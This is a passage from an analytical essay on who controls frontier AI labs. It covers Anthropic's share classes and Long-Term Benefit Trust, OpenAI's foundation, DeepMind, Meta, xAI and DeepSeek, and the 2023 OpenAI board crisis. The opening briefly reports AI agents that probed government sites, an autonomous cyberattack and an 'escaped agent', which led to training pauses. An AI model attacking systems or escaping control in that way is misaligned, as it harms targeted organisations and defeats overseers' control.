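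By then OpenAI had stopped some training because of the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this halt to July, and *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported it on 18 August. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The second halt came about two weeks later. OpenAI then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks and which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

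The simplest reading is that an accident forced the company to act and the philosophy came afterward. Altman could reasonably reply that his beliefs stayed the same and that the summer's events showed it was time to act on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a 2023 statement in which he, Brockman and Sutskever called for public oversight of superintelligence. In April 2026 he wrote that labs might sometimes have to solve serious safety problems together before going further. But a belief that supports both rapid release and strict limits does little to predict which one a company will choose.

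Amodei spoke before Anthropic disclosed any delay, but the decisions may not have been made in that order. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay on 30 November, and it may have begun weeks earlier. Amodei's own explanation for his September essay starts with how fast AI had advanced since the summer. The essay also came out only days after an employee had resigned over safety, as Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes. Outsiders can't tell how much the resignation affected him, and he had probably started the 3,800-word essay before it. In October, Anthropic promised to write a policy on the speed of its AI research by 15 January 2027.

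Musk's timing is the most awkward, because he signed an appeal for every lab to stop training models stronger than the best then available just after registering a company that would need time to catch up. He may have registered the company in case the appeal failed, as it did. But a pause would also have helped him, and we can't tell from his signature which reason mattered more.

A founder's decision to give something up is strong evidence of his beliefs only if an opportunist would have had reason to avoid it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a founder is equally likely to be a believer or an opportunist. If 90% of believers and 80% of opportunists would publish a model's weights, publishing them raises the chance that he is a believer from 50% to only 53%. If half of believers but only a tenth of opportunists would stop an expensive training run, stopping one raises that chance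 from 50% to 83%.

Altman's purchases of computing power, Amodei's decision to compete at the frontier and Zuckerberg's early open releases each suited both the man's beliefs and his company's interests, and nothing the three have published since can show which one moved them. OpenAI's September halt looks more like a decision made against the company's interests, since the company says that it came "at a real competitive cost". But a purely self-interested leader might also have stopped, because lawmakers were pressing labs to slow down and another escaped agent could have hurt OpenAI far more than losing a few weeks of training.

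Private documents written before a decision would be better evidence than essays written after it. Amodei's 2020 memo is one such document, and it gives a figure of 75% public good. An outsider who knew how Anthropic divides its staff and computing power could check how close the company has come to that figure, though this would first require agreement on whether training a stronger Claude counts as public good or market.

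## Who holds the deciding votes at each lab?

A founder's beliefs count for more if nobody can outvote or dismiss him. Whether anyone can do so depends mainly on who elects the directors, since they appoint the chief executive, and on who wins the other shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls both kinds of vote at Meta. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, but the co-founders can win almost every other vote.

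### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *Anthropic prices initial public offering*, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares by the time the sale closed the next day, according to the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026). They paid about $94 billion and got a financial stake with very little control. Their shares belong to Class A, one of five classes listed in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

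| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
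| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's largest outside investors cannot vote on general matters. Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, which Zinner (2026) analyses in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public sale. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into a fund for donations and other work that supports its mission. Together with Amazon's and Google's holdings, this means about a third of the company's shares carry no vote on general matters.

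### How the founders' 50.1% works

The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist. If Class A casts 10 billion votes, Class F casts

10 billion × 50.1 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 10.04 billion.

Even if all the Class A votes went against the founders, the founders would still win by 40 million votes. The real margin would be wider, because many small shareholders never vote and the founders also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg estimates that each founder owns about 240 million of them, or 1.68 billion for all seven. In this example, those shares would raise the founders' total to about 58% of the general vote.

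Selling more shares would not weaken the founders' control. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold 2.5 billion Class N shares this way, Class A would have 12.5 billion votes and Class F would automatically have about 12.55 billion.

The founders can also keep control with a very small financial stake. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted to insulate its founders from outside shareholders. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company at the time, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that founders could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. The remaining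 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price but only about 0.03% of the company.

A majority of the continuing founders directs the Class F vote, so four people can currently decide it. If only three founders remained, two would be enough. No single founder controls the vote, and Amodei's six co-founders could outvote him, which makes his position weaker than Zuckerberg's at Meta.

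If the founders have no majority, Class F votes are split in the same proportion as Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support. 60% of Class F votes then also count in favour, and the proposal passes. A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to Class A shareholders, which gives the founders a good reason to settle disagreements in private. An earlier version of the plan gave staff this kind of power. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that a special class of employee stock would break ties on some matters.

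The general vote elects three of the seven directors and decides shareholder proposals. If an investor proposed that Anthropic pause training, for example, the founders could defeat the proposal by themselves. They have less power over a merger, which in Delaware usually needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The founders could block a merger that the board wanted, but they could not force through one that the board opposed.

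Class F lapses after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, but they could not take over the company quickly. The directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, because a new majority of shareholders needs several elections to replace the whole board. The trust would also keep its right to elect most of the directors, since the Class T share has no expiry date.

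### What the trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023, has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026. Anthropic planned for the trust's power over the board to grow in stages, as it explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation, a way to commit the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit.

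The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The lack of a safety specialist matters less if the trust's main job is to choose capable directors, but it could matter a great deal if trustees had to judge whether a chief executive was underestimating a technical danger.

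Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. The founders helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Shareholders cannot vote out a trustee who turns out to be passive or mistaken.

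The power of Anthropic's trustees is indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought the chief executive was reckless, they could replace the four directors they choose with people who agreed, and those four could outvote the other three and dismiss him. To stop the release of a single model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene with management. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic to defer to its board on such a release.

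The trust's four-to-three majority on the board also disappears if one of its directors is missing. In early October its directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trustees' delay in replacing Kreps had therefore left the trust's directors without a majority for about five months. It had also given Dario Amodei the deciding vote on ties, because the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break them unless he had a conflict of interest.

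Even under the new charter Anthropic adopted when it listed, the trust's directors can outvote everyone else only if the trust fills all four of its seats and all four directors agree. Zinner adds that one of those seats requires additional approval. If somebody withheld it, the trust could be back to three directors.

The trust must also give advance notice of a new trustee to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes one of the founders, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company", KSL reports. Advance notice is much weaker than a veto, but it gives the founders time to object before an appointment takes effect.

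### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks, and employees have more power than their limited voting rights suggest.

The S-1's cover page neither confirms nor rules out this reading. It restricts Class E to "certain limited matters" and refers readers to later sections for the details. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections, which suggests that staff would vote on changes to parts of the governance structure rather than on whether to release a model. An override of the trust would fit that description, but so would a rule that only lets staff block changes. With only a blocking vote, staff could protect the trust but could not help the founders remove it.

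By loops's reading, other shareholders could not override the trust under the charter in force before the listing. They could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and the support of large majorities in several share classes. Any way of dismantling the trust, loops therefore assumed, must be in the trust's founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz's account differs because he was describing the structure that would replace this one.

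Stockholders have had some way to override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since the beginning. Anthropic explained in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, since the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors could use the override. The paper also objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

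The threshold determines how many shares a group needs to protect the trust. If the failsafe required 85% of voting shares, any group with more than 15% could protect the trust by refusing to vote against it. If it required only 60%, the group would need more than 40%. These percentages are invented, but they show why critics wanted the actual terms rather than a general description.

If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. That would protect Anthropic from a shareholder campaign for faster profits, but it would give the trust little power over founders who had staff support. The trustees could safely dismiss the chief executive only if they expected many employees to accept the decision. OpenAI's directors lost that kind of contest in 2023. The trust would still be useful when staff shared its worries, because the founders would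 then lack the votes to stop it from acting.

Anthropic disclosed much more about the trust in the weeks around its listing. On 7 October, loops was still asking for the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which might affect how the trust chooses directors. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. The S-1 followed four days later, and the final prospectus explained how trustees take office, how long they serve and whom they must notify.

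These disclosures show who picks the trustees, but they do less to answer AI Lab Watch's objection, which was about who can take away the trustees' power. To judge that, outsiders need the exact wording of the amendment rules, including who votes, what majority is required and whether the trustees can block an amendment. A prospectus summary is a poor substitute because it could omit an exception that reverses the result.

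### OpenAI's foundation and its conditions

On paper, OpenAI's chain of command is simpler because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. Other shareholders cannot appoint any, however many shares they own. In October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held about 47%. Microsoft's percentage will have fallen as OpenAI sold new shares, unless Microsoft bought enough of them to maintain it.

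The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board they are supposed to oversee. In October 2026 the exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the Foundation in September and attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. These two directors met the minimum that Delaware's attorney general had asked OpenAI to reach within a year of the restructuring.

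If all eleven Foundation directors voted on replacing the commercial board, six would have to agree, and at least four of those six would be overruling a board on which they also sit. They might still do it if they changed their minds or regretted a decision, but Kolter and Christiano alone would be four votes short. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. She also said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

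The attorneys general's conditions are harder for OpenAI to change than its own policies. California's are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the state, so the company cannot quietly rewrite them. The memorandum confirms the Foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's power to halt a release. Anthropic's trust is not backed by a comparable agreement with a public official. But a state can enforce its conditions only if it learns of a breach, and Aprill points out that OpenAI does not have to publish much about its governance.

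At OpenAI, the decision on most releases belongs to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group of staff assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. Requiring its approval in advance would give it more authority, because delay or uncertainty would then keep a model from the public.

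If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to disclose far more about its charter, its voting rights and what could end the Foundation's control. The sale would not by itself give the new shareholders any say over directors.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. Demis Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai or Alphabet's board could replace Hassabis without asking anyone at DeepMind.

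DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, in the hope that no single company would control very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without one. DeepMind therefore has no formal power to refuse an instruction from its owner, though it has a respected leader and a lot of scientific prestige.

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares and together hold just over half of all votes, according to Alphabet's recent annual filings. Neither has held an executive post since 2019, though both sit on the board.

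Page and Brin each have about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so they control the company only when they agree. If they disagreed over whether to keep Pichai's supporters on the board, the other shareholders would decide. Anthropic's founders face a similar risk if they deadlock, but unlike Page and Brin, they have agreed to let a majority of them cast all their votes as a block.

Most of the stock that Alphabet awards to employees is Class C, which carries no vote. A DeepMind researcher can therefore own a valuable stake in the company without being able to vote for its directors.

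### Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg's control of Meta is the most straightforward case. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, so in 2025 he had about 61% of the votes while owning around 13% of the company's stock. The board could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors, so the dismissal would last only if he accepted it.

Zuckerberg could also let Meta raise a great deal of money by selling shares without losing control. His share of the votes would fall from 61% to 50% only if new shares, all issued to others, increased the total number of votes by more than a fifth. In October, KSL listed a story about a possible $95 billion share sale to pay for AI. A sale of that size would be far too small to bring him down to 50% unless Meta sold the shares at a small fraction of their usual price. Zuckerberg therefore didn't need any other shareholder's support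 when he reversed his policy on open weights.

Elon Musk's lab, xAI, has changed its structure more often. It began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in 2024. In 2025 it took over X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026, so decisions about Grok are now made inside SpaceX.

Before that purchase, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX and held 79% of its votes. He was also xAI's most important shareholder, so paying for xAI with SpaceX shares probably didn't threaten his voting majority. As at Meta, the directors can formally appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but Musk, who holds that job, has enough votes to replace them.

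The merger may still have changed who can influence Musk in practice. A SpaceX shareholder or government customer who cares mainly about rockets might object if Grok endangered a launch contract. Neither could outvote him, but xAI's mistakes can now harm his interests at SpaceX, which was not true when the companies were separate.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a private Chinese company and publishes no prospectus or similar document. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the company, owned about 84% of it, partly through other firms, according to Chinese company records that journalists examined in early 2025. That exceeds the two-thirds majority that Chinese law requires for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles.

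The figure is old, and DeepSeek may have issued shares since. Liang would keep his two-thirds majority until new investors held about a fifth of the enlarged company, and his simple majority until they held about 40%. An investor with a smaller stake could still negotiate a veto by contract, which would not appear in the ownership percentages.

His ownership is economic as well as legal, unlike that of Anthropic's founders. If keeping a model's weights private would have earned DeepSeek another $1 billion, publishing them costs Liang about $840 million, based on the 2025 figures. Anthropic's founders together own roughly a tenth of their company, so they would bear about $100 million of the same loss and decide for the shareholders who bear the other $900 million. They therefore lose less of their own money when they put the mission first, including when that decision is wrong.

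### The six labs compared

Anthropic is the only lab where staff get a vote simply for being employees. Elsewhere, staff can vote only if they own voting shares, and a founder or foundation can outvote them or appoint the board without them. At three labs, the founder can replace the directors who oversee him, so the board's legal right to dismiss him gives it little power over him.

| Lab | Who can remove the chief executive? | Who elects the board? | What can staff vote on? |
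|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, on which the trust's four directors are a majority if every seat is full | The trust elects four directors. The general vote, which the founders control, elects three | Certain limited matters through Class E, and general matters through any Class A shares they own |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace | The Foundation | No vote on directors |
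| Google DeepMind | Pichai or Alphabet's board can remove Hassabis. The board can remove Pichai | Alphabet's shareholders. Page and Brin have just over half of the votes if they agree | Nothing through Class C shares |
| Meta | The board, though Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg | General matters through their own shares, but he can outvote them |
| xAI | SpaceX's board, though Musk can replace it | Musk | General matters through any voting SpaceX shares, but he can outvote them |
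| DeepSeek | In effect, only Liang, on the 2025 ownership figures | Liang | No staff vote is publicly known |

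## What happened when formal powers were tested?

People have openly fought over legal control of a frontier lab at least three times. OpenAI's founders fought over it in 2017, OpenAI's board and chief executive fought over it in 2023, and DeepMind negotiated with Google for years until 2021. The votes mattered each time, but so did who could take money, staff or computing power elsewhere.

### The founders' quarrel of 2017

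By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed. They began to plan a for-profit company and then had to decide who would control it.

Musk was the main funder and co-chaired the non-profit's board with Altman. Emails made public through his later lawsuit show that in September 2017 he proposed that the first investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever took the other three seats. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company," he wrote, though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or even 16. Four seats are a majority on a board of seven but only a third of a board of 12, so the others had to trust him to let the board grow.

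On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman. He objected that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, and that Musk himself feared Hassabis would create one at DeepMind. Sutskever also asked Altman why he cared so much about becoming chief executive. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying with the non-profit.

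Early in 2018 Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had also wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk was suing Altman at the time, so the emails are better evidence than Altman's memory, and they support Altman's account of the demand for control.

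Musk's leverage came from his money, about $38 million in OpenAI's first years according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He could stop giving, but he could not make the researchers work for him. His departure left OpenAI short of funds. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which became its dominant backer after the founders had turned down Musk in that role.

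### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the outsiders Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. The directors chose their own successors, so no investor could replace them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, put Microsoft's stake in the subsidiary at 49%, with up to $13 billion committed, but Microsoft had no seat on the board. OpenAI had warned every investor to view its investment "in the spirit of a donation".

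| Date | The board | Staff and investors |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Dismissed Altman by video call and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive | Brockman resigned. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice |
| 18 November | Stood by its decision | Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return |
| 19 November | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues |
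| 20 November | Sutskever publicly regretted his part | About 700 of 770 staff threatened to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned |
| 22 November | Agreed to reinstate Altman | Staff stayed |

The board said it fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples in public. Staff had money at stake, because Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year.

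D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The old board won some concessions from Altman, who stayed off the board until March 2024 and accepted an outside investigation. The new directors had the same legal right to dismiss him as the old ones.

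### What the directors knew

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In October 2025 testimony, partly reproduced in the forum post *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said it had not seemed feasible until several directors left, after which most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The vacancies gave the remaining directors their chance to act, while their legal powers stayed the same.

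At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people named in it, and he did not recall any director suggesting that he do so. One accusation concerned a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. He testified that he did not know whether the review took place and had only second-hand knowledge of whether Altman supported it. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

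Other witnesses supported the general complaint from their own experience. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, and Toner told the court that there was no single cause, according to Newsday. Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Murati and Sutskever have both founded rival companies, which gives them a reason to criticise him. But Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so the trial could have cost him a great deal of money.

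The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to it. Many reports instead described the dismissal as a fight over safety. The two explanations are related, because part-time directors learn about safety largely from the chief executive and cannot oversee it if they cannot believe him. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but also that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

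### Why did the board give way?

After Altman and Brockman left the board, four directors remained. The other three still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides, so they were not outvoted when they retreated.

Loyalty to Altman is one possible explanation for why staff signed the letter. If it were the main one, people without shares should have signed about as readily as people with them, and some should have acted before anyone offered them another job. Brockman and three senior researchers did resign on the first day. But signing evidently did not require much faith in Altman, because the signatories included Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence against him, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him.

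The planned share sale gave many staff a strong reason to want the old management back, and Microsoft promised to match their pay if they moved there. If money was the main reason staff signed the letter, those with the most shares to sell should have signed at higher rates than those with nothing to lose, but nobody has published figures that would test this. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares that weekend, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

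OpenAI's directors resisted the investors for two days and gave way only after most of the staff had somewhere to go. The case for investor leverage would be stronger if they had held out against staff until Microsoft threatened to withhold money or computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. He testified that he had asked the board for clarity and planned to hire OpenAI's people if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A credible job offer made the staff's threat to leave much stronger, so he did not need to demand anything.

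Suppose staying at OpenAI is worth 10 to an employee if everyone stays, and 10 × (1 − x) if a share x of her colleagues leaves. If her best outside job is worth 3, she will leave only if she expects more than 70% of them to go. If Microsoft then offers her the same work with the same colleagues, which she values at 6, she will leave if she expects more than 40% to go. Each new signature raises the share she expects to leave. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer are hard to separate.

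The letter may have been partly a bluff, but the directors could find out only by risking the company. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many staff had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressured by colleagues to sign.

What is known points to the last explanation, that the board prepared badly and explained itself badly. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors had not secured the public support even of Murati, their own choice as interim chief executive. Shear, who replaced her, reportedly threatened to leave unless the board could document its reasons. The best test of this explanation would be a similar dismissal in which directors set out their evidence to staff at once, but there isn't one.

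The board probably lost the staff's trust because it prepared poorly, and the share sale and Microsoft's offer then made it easier for staff to fight the board. A better explanation might have reduced the number of signatures, but it might still have failed because the sale would have been in doubt whatever the board said. A Harvard Law Review article, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, credits both Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" with restoring Altman, and the evidence supports this.

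### Musk v. OpenAI

In 2024, after the board had failed to remove Altman, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the charity he had funded. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the conversion to a for-profit company and order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the non-profit $150 billion.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, told the jury that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. He also thought that no board should accept the release of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. But he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove that such a release had happened. Sutskever had got the same accusation second-hand from Murati.

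Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits* explains that the limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she saw substantial evidence for the finding and suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Musk said he would appeal. Such appeals often take more than a year, so the dismissal probably still stood in December 2026.

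### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to gain formal powers. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board. In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that an agreement from the time of the sale would give this board control of any general AI DeepMind created. Google has not published the agreement or the board's membership.

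At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's founders announced a plan to make the lab a "global interest company" outside Google, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parmy Olson in May 2021. They hoped for a legal structure like that of a non-profit. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that talks with Google had ended without an agreement. A panel of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

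Google had little reason to agree. It already owned DeepMind. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Researchers who left would have had to give up their code and Google's chips, and would have needed another backer willing to spend on that scale, such as OpenAI's staff had by the third day of their dispute.

The founders' bargaining position was probably strongest before the sale, when Facebook was also interested in buying DeepMind. Afterwards, any promise they could not enforce depended on Google's goodwill. But two years after the talks failed, Google put Hassabis in charge of its combined AI research, which gave him authority over far more people and computing power, though still no legal independence.

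### Can a mission's guardians be too independent?

Critics usually worry that directors appointed to protect a mission will give in to investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, argue that such directors may also do too much. They call these directors guardians, meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Nobody can dismiss guardians for poor judgement, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to write a contract that rewards them for serving it well.

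Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an eleven-member board with nine independent directors, who chose their own successors and protected the company's social mission and brand. Unilever controlled the company's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive. The two sides kept their disagreements private for about 20 years.

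That peace ended in July 2021, when the independent directors decided, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. They wanted to stop sales in the occupied territories, and Israeli law did not let the licensee refuse to sell there while selling elsewhere in the country. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent company introduced term limits and a code of conduct that led all the independent directors to leave.

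Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board endangered investors' interests, Altman stayed, and safety-minded staff left. Some trial testimony supports them. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the jury that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience and that OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024.

The argument rests on a very small sample of two cases, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the announcement, but it published disappointing results at about the same time. At OpenAI, some of the safety staff might have left anyway. Sutskever had been unhappy with Altman for at least a year, and the Amodeis had left in 2020, before the failed attempt to dismiss him.

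The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI were also less insulated than they looked. Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board by transferring the business, and staff and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to retreat within days. So the two cases can equally support the view that the boards had too little power. They made decisions they could not carry through, and a board with firmer control of assets or more support among staff might have protected its mission.

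Fried and Reiter favour giving investors a way to remove guardians, as Anthropic did when it let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its trust. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says he expects guardians who face this threat to use their power moderately, because "they can't go too far". One objection is that guardians matter most when protecting the public would be very expensive for investors, which is also when investors have the most reason to remove them.

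Suppose halting a release would cost investors $50 billion but spare the world an expected $400 billion of damage, including $8 billion (2%) to the investors themselves. The halt would be well worth it for the world, but the investors would lose a net $42 billion. They would therefore remove the guardians unless the public reaction would cost them more than that.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians are more likely to do too little if investors can remove them. But they doubt that investors would use this power when humanity was really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government action. Investors would hold back for these reasons only if they recognised the danger in time, and people inside the labs, who know far more, still disagree about how large it is.

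Fried and Reiter also wrote before Anthropic's listing. On Mowshowitz's reading, the listing moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. If so, outside shareholders no longer have the protection that Fried and Reiter recommend.

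## How far can staff change the direction?

Most staff at a frontier lab cannot vote out a director, so their influence depends on speaking up or withholding their work. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such influence in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Loyal members put off leaving, which gives them more time to object.

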